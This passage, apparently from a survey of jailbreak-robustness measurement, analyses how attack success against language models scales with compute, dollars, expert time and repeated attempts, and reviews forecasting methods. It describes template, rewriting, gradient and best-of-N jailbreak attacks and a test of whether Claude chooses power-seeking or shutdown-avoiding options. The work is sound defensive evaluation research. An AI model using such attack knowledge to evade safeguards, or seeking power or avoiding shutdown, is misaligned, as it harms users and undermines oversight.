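| Stage | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% (9.2) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (59.3) |
| SFT | 50% (52.4) | 42% (not reached) | 31% (not reached) |
| DPO | 67% (40.9) | 75% (79.9) | 52% (521.2) |
| RLVR | 90% (25.7) | 79% (72.4) | 54% (503.6) |

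The SFT version was the hardest to attack by every measure, and the later training stages removed part of that protection. The JailbreakBench results show the same pattern. A developer who tested only the finished model would not have known that an earlier version resisted attacks better.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have weakened refusals, but they tested neither explanation. They also sent no harmless requests, so the SFT version may refuse more requests of every kind, not just harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth's method distinguishes between these two possibilities.

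Ordinary success rates rank the four stages in nearly the same order as computation does, but measuring computation also indicates how much easier an attack became. Between DPO and RLVR, for example, the computation needed to reach 50% success with templates fell by 37%.

The 50% threshold makes the SFT row hard to interpret. The ten seeds average 50% risk under the template attack, so some probably ended below 50%, and for those the compute to 50% risk is infinite. The published average of 52.4 TFLOPs is finite, so it probably excludes those seeds and understates the compute needed to attack the model. The rewriting and gradient attacks on the same model both have infinite values, which makes them look equally ineffective, although the rewriting attack gained seven times as much risk per TFLOP.

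### Safety training with opposite effects

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Both have about 4 billion parameters, so model size does not affect this comparison either.

| Attack | Success within ten steps, before → after safety training | TFLOPs to 50% risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| Rewriting | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
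| Gradient | 36% → 67% | not reached → 189.0 |

Safety training reduced the rewriting attack's success rate by 23 points and raised the gradient attack's by 31. The same pattern appears on JailbreakBench, where the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 96% to 74% and the gradient attack's rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because the model was trained on hostile requests in natural language, while the gradient attack produces strings that no person would write. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the study isolates the effect of the training data.

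Whether the safety training worked depends on how a tester combines the three rows. The plain average of the success rates barely changes, from 73% to 75%, while the highest of the three falls from 98% to 83%. An attacker who wants half the requests answered on the smallest possible budget would use templates on either version, and would need a 16% larger budget after the safety training.

The gradient result matters less to such an attacker than the size of the change suggests, because templates succeed more often (83% against 67%) with about an eighth of the computation. It matters more to a developer who hopes safety training makes a model resistant in general. Which attack needs the least computation also depends on the success rate the attacker wants. Templates never exceeded 86% on the original Qwen3-4B, so an attacker aiming for 90% would have needed the rewriting attack.

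Some of the rewriting attack's successes are doubtful, because the judge received the reworded request and not the original, and rewording can remove the harm. In one of the study's examples, a request about downloading pirated files undetected had become one about sharing open-source software by the tenth step. The judge marked the response as unsafe even though it was ordinary advice. If such errors were more common for one version of the model, they would account for part of the 23-point fall.

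The ranking of models is almost identical on the two request lists, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 for each attack. We can learn little about the judge from this agreement, because the same judge scored both lists. The lists also overlap, since JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench.

Overall figures also hide differences between kinds of harm. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, reaching 50% on harassment requests took about five times as much computation as on cybercrime requests. On cybercrime, the attack raised risk more per TFLOP after safety training than before. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some harms much better than others.

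### How much of the cost is size

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, show what happens to the metric when size changes.

| Model size | Gradient attack: success | TFLOPs to 50% risk | Template attack: success | TFLOPs to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

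The budget needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack from the smallest model to the largest. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model protects it well against attacks that need a large budget but hardly at all against those that need a small one.

Much of the twentyfold increase comes from measuring the attacker's budget in FLOPs. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each run of it takes about 15 times as many FLOPs, even if the attack needs the same number of steps. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves a factor of about 1.3 for any real increase in resistance. (The true factor is somewhat higher, because the judge's compute does not grow with the model under attack.) Success rates at ten steps avoid this problem, and they fall from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was harder to break with the gradient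 attack, but by much less than a factor of twenty.

The judge's compute distorts the template figures in the other direction. Generating ten responses from the smallest model would take about 3 TFLOPs at most, yet the published figure for reaching 50% is 8.2. At least 60% of that total must therefore come from the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses about the same compute whichever model it is checking. This fixed amount makes the total grow less from one model size to the next, so the 2.8-fold and twentyfold increases aren't comparable. An attacker who reads the responses personally uses no compute for judging.

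The absolute figures also need care. The study reports an average judge input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By its own formula, a single check would then take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than three times the entire total of 8.2 TFLOPs. These totals shouldn't be converted into money or energy until this discrepancy is resolved. Comparisons between models of the same size under the same attack are safer, because an error in the judge's compute would affect both similarly.

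A larger model takes more compute to run, so FLOPs are a fair measure of the compute an attacker uses, but they don't reliably show how well the model refuses. A developer who wants to know whether safety training worked should compare models of equal size, as the Tulu 3 and Qwen3-4B tests do, or divide each total by the FLOPs needed to generate one response.

Attackers can also save some compute by searching for attacks on a small model and then using them on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack texts on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few search steps on the small model and then leveled off.

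Other evidence also suggests that more capable models are not automatically harder to attack. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares models' scores on a standard capability test with the success of attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

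### When two curves cross

The rewriting attack succeeded more often on the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B than on the original when the attacker used little computation, but less often when the attacker used more. Which model is safer against this attack therefore depends on the attacker's budget. A company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests might prefer the original, while the developer of an open-weight model, whose users can keep trying, would prefer the safety-trained one.

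In an invented example, a tester reduces two crossing curves to one number. At 10, 20, 50 and 100 TFLOPs, attacks on model A succeed on 40%, 44%, 48% and 55% of requests. For model B, the figures are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Both curves start at zero, and straight lines join the points.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 10 TFLOPs | 40% | 10% | B |
| Success at 100 TFLOPs | 55% | 90% | A |
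| First tested budget with at least 25% success | 10 TFLOPs | 20 TFLOPs | B |
| First tested budget with at least 50% success | 100 TFLOPs | 50 TFLOPs | A |
| Average success from 0 to 20 TFLOPs | 31% | 12.5% | B |
| Average success from 0 to 100 TFLOPs | 46% | 54% | A |

Any kind of summary can make either model look safer. The success rate at a single budget doesn't show how quickly the attack reached that rate or whether it was still improving. A reader who sees only a 55% success rate against model A at 100 TFLOPs can't tell that the rate had already reached 40% at 10 TFLOPs.

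A threshold records only the compute at which the attack reaches one level and discards the rest of the curve. Model B's compute to 50% risk would be the same if its curve leveled off at 60% instead of reaching 90%. An attack that levels off at 49% and one that never works would both get a value of infinity.

The area uses the whole curve, but very different curves can have the same area. It also depends on where the tester stops. Because it weights every TFLOP equally, the high-compute end dominates. In the example, half of the area's range lies between 50 and 100 TFLOPs, which an attacker with a small budget never reaches. In Ehghaghi's tests, the stopping point also differs between models. Each model gets ten steps, but trials against an easily broken model end early, so its curve covers a shorter range of compute than a resistant model's. Their average efficiencies are therefore taken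 over different ranges.

If one model's curve lies above the other's at every budget, none of these choices can reverse the ranking, as long as the tester applies the same budgets to both models. Publishing both curves lets readers check whether they cross.

### Attacks missing from the curve

A curve of success against budget covers only the attacks the tester tried, so a better attack can raise it without any change to the model. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that adding repeated sampling raised measured success by up to 37 percentage points at equal computation. The curve also stops at the largest budget tested, so success at larger budgets can only be forecast.

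Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try attacks that adapt to a particular defense, which they acknowledge would probably show the models to be less robust. Their ten-step limit is also short for the gradient attack. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues calculate that generating a single response accounts for less than 0.01% of that attack's computation at its usual settings. In a ten-step run it would account for about 0.2%, so the usual run uses at least roughly twenty times as much computation. The gradient attack's low success rates may therefore be mostly due to the ten-step limit.

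The same caution applies when the budget is in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many requests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological or cyber threats.

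Finding a successful attack cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the search found none after more than $14,200, so that figure is a lower bound on the cost. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3% for attacks of that kind.

The attacker's expertise changed the price considerably. On Grok, 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks (about 6%), while 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385 (77%). A dollar figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the attacker was. It may also partly reflect what each provider charges per response, since a provider that doubled its prices would look more secure without improving any safeguard.

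FAR.AI describes the standard behind its test as a floor. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for the GPT-5.6 models records that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The testers had more access than an ordinary user, but if this secondhand account is accurate, specialists could quickly jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol even though it withstood more than $14,200 of known techniques in FAR.AI's test.

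### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Finding such a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

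Each of these times comes from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If search times vary like the wait for a first success in repeated independent attempts, two equally well-defended systems would differ at least fivefold in a third of comparisons and at least 42-fold in about one in twenty. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 40-fold gap, but it could easily produce the smaller differences in a ranking of several models.

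The two times also measure different kinds of work. The expert broke into the first system with a publicly known vulnerability, while the second required a new attack. Expert hours measure how long it takes to discover such an attack, but once someone publishes it, other people can use it in minutes until the provider fixes the problem.

Later tests have produced similar times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The earlier seven-hour result concerned a different domain, and a difference of one hour could easily be due to chance, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final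 version worked.

A measure of expert time can also leave out a great deal of computation. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes specialists at the UK AI Security Institute using custom software to send a model thousands of automated prompts until it answered a request about a biological weapon. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools replace expert hours with queries and computation, so a safeguard that once took seven hours of skilled work to defeat may later take much less. A report of expert time should therefore include the number of queries and the tools the expert had.

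The institute found that open-weight models generally took far less time to break than well-defended hosted ones. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so the easiest attack may be one that no prompt-based curve includes. A hosted provider can also change its safeguards after a successful attack, so that the next attacker has to start searching again. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so an attack that takes one expert seven hours to find keeps working on those copies for everyone who learns of it.

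## Forecasts from small tests to many more attempts

A robustness curve ends at the largest number of attempts the tester could run. An attacker may be able to make more, and a popular service may receive more harmful requests in a day than any test contains. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast results at scales they can't test. They need such forecasts most when a small test has found no harm.

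### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and none produces a harmful response. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

Any rate above 1% would have produced at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. The rule of three gives almost the same limit, about $3/n$ after $n$ trials with no harmful responses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million such trials.

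If the 300 trials were all attempts at one request, that request could still have a 1% chance of success per attempt, which would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 300 attempts. A one-in-a-million failure has only a 0.03% chance of appearing in a test of 300 trials, but a 63% chance of appearing in a million.

If the tester instead sampled each of 300 randomly chosen requests once, the limit applies to the average success rate over requests of that kind, and 1% of them might succeed every time. Thirty responses to each of ten requests also make 300 responses, but they aren't 300 independent trials of the average. If responses to the same request always agree, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%.

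These limits are loose because they hold no matter how success probabilities vary between requests. Forecasting what will actually happen requires an assumption about that variation.

### A power law in the number of attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found a regular pattern when they repeated an attack that makes random surface changes to a request. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests and reviewed every flagged response by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With the attack, its any-of-K rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

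If $A(K)$ is the any-of-K rate, the pattern is

$$-\log A(K) \approx aK^{-b}.$$

This is a power law, so the left side shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, a drop of about 47% per tenfold increase.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the rate at 10,000, or at 7,200 for attacks with images or audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

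### From the spread between requests to a forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the power law by the spread of probabilities between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that per-request probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

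The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability equal to one. A small $\alpha$ puts many requests close to zero, and a small $\beta$ puts many close to one.

Averaging $(1-p)^K$, the chance that $K$ attempts at a request all fail, over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that still haven't succeeded:

$$1-A(K) = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx C K^{-\alpha},$$

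where $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not on $K$. The requests left after many attempts are mostly those with a probability below about $1/K$, and the share of a Beta distribution below $1/K$ is roughly proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$.

A tester who has made $n$ attempts at each request already knows $A(n)$. Dividing the formula for $K$ attempts by the formula for $n$ removes $C$ and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

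$$A(K) \approx 1-[1-A(n)]\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share without a success by $0.1^{0.3}$, or about 0.5, so that share should fall from 60% to 30% after 1,000 attempts and to 15% after 10,000. The forecast success rate is therefore 70% after 1,000 attempts and 85% after 10,000.

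To estimate $\alpha$, the method counts the successes for each request and finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. It then treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as having a small, unknown probability of success. Feng and colleagues' baseline instead puts each request's observed success rate into the any-of-K formula, so a request with no successes keeps a probability of zero however large K is. In the example, the baseline could never forecast more than 40%.

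Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they collected 10,000 responses per request, then used random subsets of 100 responses to forecast how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The 12 published errors average 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. The abstract also gives 1.66, but the introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

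The largest error was 6.05 points, when the method forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. All the true rates were above 72%, and five were above 98%, so the experiment provides little evidence about models on which attacks rarely succeed.

Nine of the 12 combinations showed no significant departure from a Beta distribution in a statistical check. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success probabilities near 0% or 100%. Passing this check only weakly supports a forecast to many more attempts, because the forecast depends on the requests with the smallest probabilities. Most requests with a probability well below 1% show no successes in 100 attempts, so there is little data on how their probabilities are spread.

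### When the better attack depends on the number of attempts

The value of $\alpha$ controls how fast an attack improves with repetition, so the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with an attack from a specially trained model on GPT-4.1-mini. Their fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 15% for random text changes and 27% for the trained attack. By 15 attempts, random text changes had the higher success rate, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

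The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37 for random text changes and 0.16 for the trained attack. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, as the formula implies. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but their own results contradict this.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compared two defenses for Gemma 2 9B by trying each of 100 requests 100 times against each defense. The model gave 23 harmful responses in 10,000 attempts when it checked the request itself before answering, and 444 when a separate classifier screened the requests. The rate per attempt differed almost twentyfold, but a persistent attacker would have done about equally well against either defense, since 12 requests succeeded at least once against the self-check and 10 against the classifier.

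### How many attempts a target takes

The anchored formula can also answer the reverse question. Feng and colleagues define Budget@τ as the number of attempts per request needed to reach an any-of-K rate of τ:

$$K_\tau \approx n\left[\frac{1-A(n)}{1-\tau}\right]^{1/\alpha}.$$

This number is easy to explain to non-statisticians, but it is far more sensitive to errors in $\alpha$ than a forecast of the success rate is. The table continues the example with 40% success after 100 attempts.

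| Estimated α | Forecast success after 1,000 attempts | Forecast attempts for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66% | 130,000 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 39,000 |
| 0.35 | 73% | 17,000 |

Across this range of $\alpha$, the forecast success rate changes by seven points, while the forecast number of attempts changes almost eightfold. A tester who publishes the number of attempts should therefore include an interval.

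Feng and colleagues report three tests of the 95% target, each based on 200 attempts per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good forecasts, but each target required less than 2.5 times the 200 attempts already made, so they don't support a forecast of 39,000 attempts from a test of 100.

Testing more requests can improve the estimate of $\alpha$ more than making more attempts at the same requests. In a simulation of ways to divide 10,000 responses among requests, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

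### A test with 10,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues forecast results across a tenfold increase in attempts. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested a hundredfold increase, from 100 to 10,000 attempts, on two small Qwen 2.5 models and 400 AdvBench requests. The attack adds random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, so it needs access to the model's parameters.

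Biroli compared the Beta distribution with a log-normal one, in which the logarithms of the per-request probabilities form a bell curve. Under the log-normal distribution, fewer requests have extremely small probabilities, so the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than any power law.

The log-normal forecasts were more accurate for both models under all three ways of judging the responses. Forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were off by an average factor of 1.25 to 1.94 with the Beta distribution and 1.04 to 1.23 with the log-normal one. The exponent in the power law also kept rising with more attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter model under the most lenient judge, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, whereas the Beta distribution implies that it levels off at $\alpha$. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate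 the attack's success, as most of Feng's forecasts did.

Biroli's forecasts used far more data than "100 attempts" suggests. Each attempt was a new random alteration of the request, and the model gave 300 responses to each alteration. The log-normal fit therefore used 30,000 responses per request to predict a run of 10,000. The forecasts are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but they don't show that a tester can forecast as accurately from 100 responses per request.

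The end of the curve also depends on the length of the request list. After enough attempts, only the hardest one or two of the 400 requests remain unbroken, and the curve then reflects only their probabilities. When these succeed, the number of unbroken requests falls abruptly, which can look like a change in the law. Biroli found that this stage came later with longer lists. A tester with 50 requests will reach it sooner and should be more cautious about the last part of the curve.

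Biroli also forecast the effect of temperature. The paper's model divides each request's resistance into a part that temperature affects and a part that it doesn't. Using data from a temperature of 1, the model predicted harmful-response rates at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a rule that applied temperature to the whole resistance. If the result holds for other language models and attacks, a developer could estimate the effect of temperature without sampling every setting.

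### Whether every request eventually succeeds

A Beta distribution gives no request a probability of exactly zero, so SABER's forecasts always approach 100%. The log-normal distribution has the same property. Hughes and colleagues likewise suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request, which would be alarming for an open-weight model.

Some requests might never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension for this case, in which a share $\pi$ of requests has zero probability and the Beta distribution describes the rest:

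$$A(K) \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-CK^{-\alpha}\right).$$

If 30% of requests in the earlier example can never succeed and $\alpha$ is 0.3 for the others, the forecast for 1,000 attempts falls from 70% to 55%, and no number of attempts can raise success above 70%. A test of 100 attempts can hardly distinguish this case from the original, because a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of showing no success, so it looks almost the same as one that can never succeed.

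Biroli's longer runs provide a better test, but the result depends on the judge. The table shows how many of the 400 requests never received a harmful response in 10,000 attempts.

| Who judged the response harmful | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, a lenient judge | 0 | 4 |
| HarmBench classifier, a stricter judge | 5 | 25 |
| Both judges together | 39 | 43 |

Under the more lenient judge, Granite Guardian, nearly every request eventually succeeds, but many of those successes were false. Biroli labeled 500 of the 3B model's responses by hand and estimated that only 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 labeled responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so the apparent success on those requests was mostly judge error.

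The stricter counts don't prove that any request is unbreakable either. Of 96 labeled responses that neither judge had flagged, three were harmful. The run contained about 3.8 million unflagged responses, so if even 1% were harmful, the judges missed tens of thousands of successes. By the rule of three, a request with no success in 10,000 attempts could also have a success probability of up to 0.03% per attempt.

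The effect of repetition also depends on the attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested two attacks on a Llama model that used the self-check defense. One attack's success rate rose from 4.7% to 67% with repetition, while the other, which used random character changes, stayed near zero at every attempt count tested. A forecast that approaches 100% therefore follows from the chosen distribution, and current data neither confirm it nor rule it out. Until there is enough data to tell, forecasts should give a range that allows for some share of requests never succeeding.

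### Forecasting the worst of many new queries

Most queries to a hosted service are new, so the service faces a different problem from repeated attempts at the same request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries than the tester has tried. Most of them work at Anthropic.

They begin with each query's elicitation probability, which is the same as the per-request probability except that it can refer to any unwanted behavior.

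Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once.

The worst-query risk, the share of queries above the 50% threshold and the aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query exceeds the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 90% and the others have a probability of zero, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%.

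### Extending the tail of a distribution

The forecasts depend on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. In this theory, the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel pattern applies here.

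They first turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. If the tail follows the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, for high scores. The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The score that only one query in $M$ should exceed is then

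$$\psi_M = -\frac{\log M + b}{a}.$$

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) Converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk for $M$ queries.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 1% and the tenth-highest is 0.1%. A line through these two points gives the forecasts below, although a real fit would use all ten of the highest probabilities.

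| Position among queries | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\log p$ for the most dangerous query by a third. Hughes and colleagues found the same kind of power law for attempts, but theirs describes the share of requests that succeed.

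### How accurate the tail forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not yet had safety training.

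The comparison method assumed that the scores of all the queries follow a bell curve and extended that curve. Jones and colleagues call this method log-normal, but it applies the bell curve to $\log(-\log p)$, whereas Biroli's distribution applies it to $\log p$. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten into factors.

| Forecast quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
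|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | wrong by a factor of about 50 | about 240 |
| Behavior frequency | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 | about 20 | about 330 |

Measured in powers of ten, the average worst-query error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

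The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Testers can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without sampling, but the result leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling each of 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times and checking whether the responses contained a relevant keyword. The average worst-query error was only a factor of about 1.5. Part of this improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities in this test, which leave less room for errors of several powers of ten. Checking for a keyword is also a crude measure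 of harm, because a response can contain the keyword without being useful to an attacker.

### Forecasting the worst configuration

The method can also forecast across configurations. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an option under any of up to 90,000 other prompts.

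On individual questions, the Gumbel-tail method was off by an average factor of about 1.15 and the log-normal method by about 1.3. When no system prompt in the small test had raised the probability above 50%, these errors rose to about 1.5 and 1.9. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score, neither method was clearly better.

Such forecasts partly address the problem that a worst-configuration rate depends on how many configurations the tester tries. A developer who has tested 1,000 system prompts could report the highest rate found and a forecast of the highest rate among 100,000. The forecast would cover only system prompts of the kind the developer generated, so it wouldn't apply to a user who deletes the system prompt and alters the chat template. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in an open-ended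 task.

### More attempts or more queries

Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts at a fixed list of requests, while Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more new queries from the same distribution. The first kind of forecast is relevant when someone using an open-weight model has time to retry a single request many times. A company that blocks repeated requests but serves millions of people needs the second.

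Neither forecast can replace the other. A forecast that 70% of listed requests will succeed within 1,000 attempts doesn't show how dangerous the worst unlisted request is. We also can't tell how many attempts an ordinary query would take from a forecast that one query in 100,000 has a 13% elicitation probability.

Both methods require future attempts to resemble the tested ones. SABER's $\alpha$ applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. For GPT-4.1-mini under the HarmBench classifier, the three attacks had values of 0.16, 0.37 and 0.99, so a forecast for one would be badly wrong for another. Feng and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1 without an additional system prompt, and changing the temperature or adding a system prompt could change $\alpha$.

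An attacker who adapts can quickly make a forecast wrong. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random text changes alone, but only 274 when they combined those changes with a second technique. A forecast based on the first attack would have overestimated the number of attempts needed by a factor of more than twenty.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when this is false. Even a small change in the queries can greatly raise the risk. Suppose one in 1,000 of a service's queries begins to come from a new source, and each of these has a 5% elicitation probability. Among 100,000 queries, about 100 will come from that source, and the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful response is over 99%. The old test contained no queries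 from this source, so a forecast based on its ten highest scores would not account for this risk. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would help once the new queries arrive.

The tests were also limited in scale. For the largest simulated deployment, Jones and colleagues drew 500,000 queries with replacement from a pool of 100,000. They note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Forecasting at that scale means extending the line by several more powers of ten, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight over that range.

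### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Jones's method requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. If the probability is one in 100,000, a tester needs about ten million responses to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries whose probabilities are unlikely to be among the ten highest.

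*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response from far fewer samples. The tester steers a copy of the model to produce harmful responses more often, samples from that copy, and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A response that is 1,000 times more likely under the steered model therefore counts as one thousandth of a response. The weighted average estimates the original model's probability of producing a harmful response. This estimate can be too low if the original model can produce kinds of harmful responses that the steered copy rarely produces.

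*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator for individual rare events and suggests using its estimates as inputs to Jones's forecasts. Better estimates would remove some of the noise from the ten highest scores, but they can't show whether the tail follows the Gumbel pattern.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents, predicting their worst result on a large set of tasks from a small one. It also trains the agents so that their worst results are easier to forecast. Developers should still test the agents on new kinds of tasks, because training for predictable failures on one distribution of tasks doesn't guarantee them on another.

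## Re-analyses of published attack success rates

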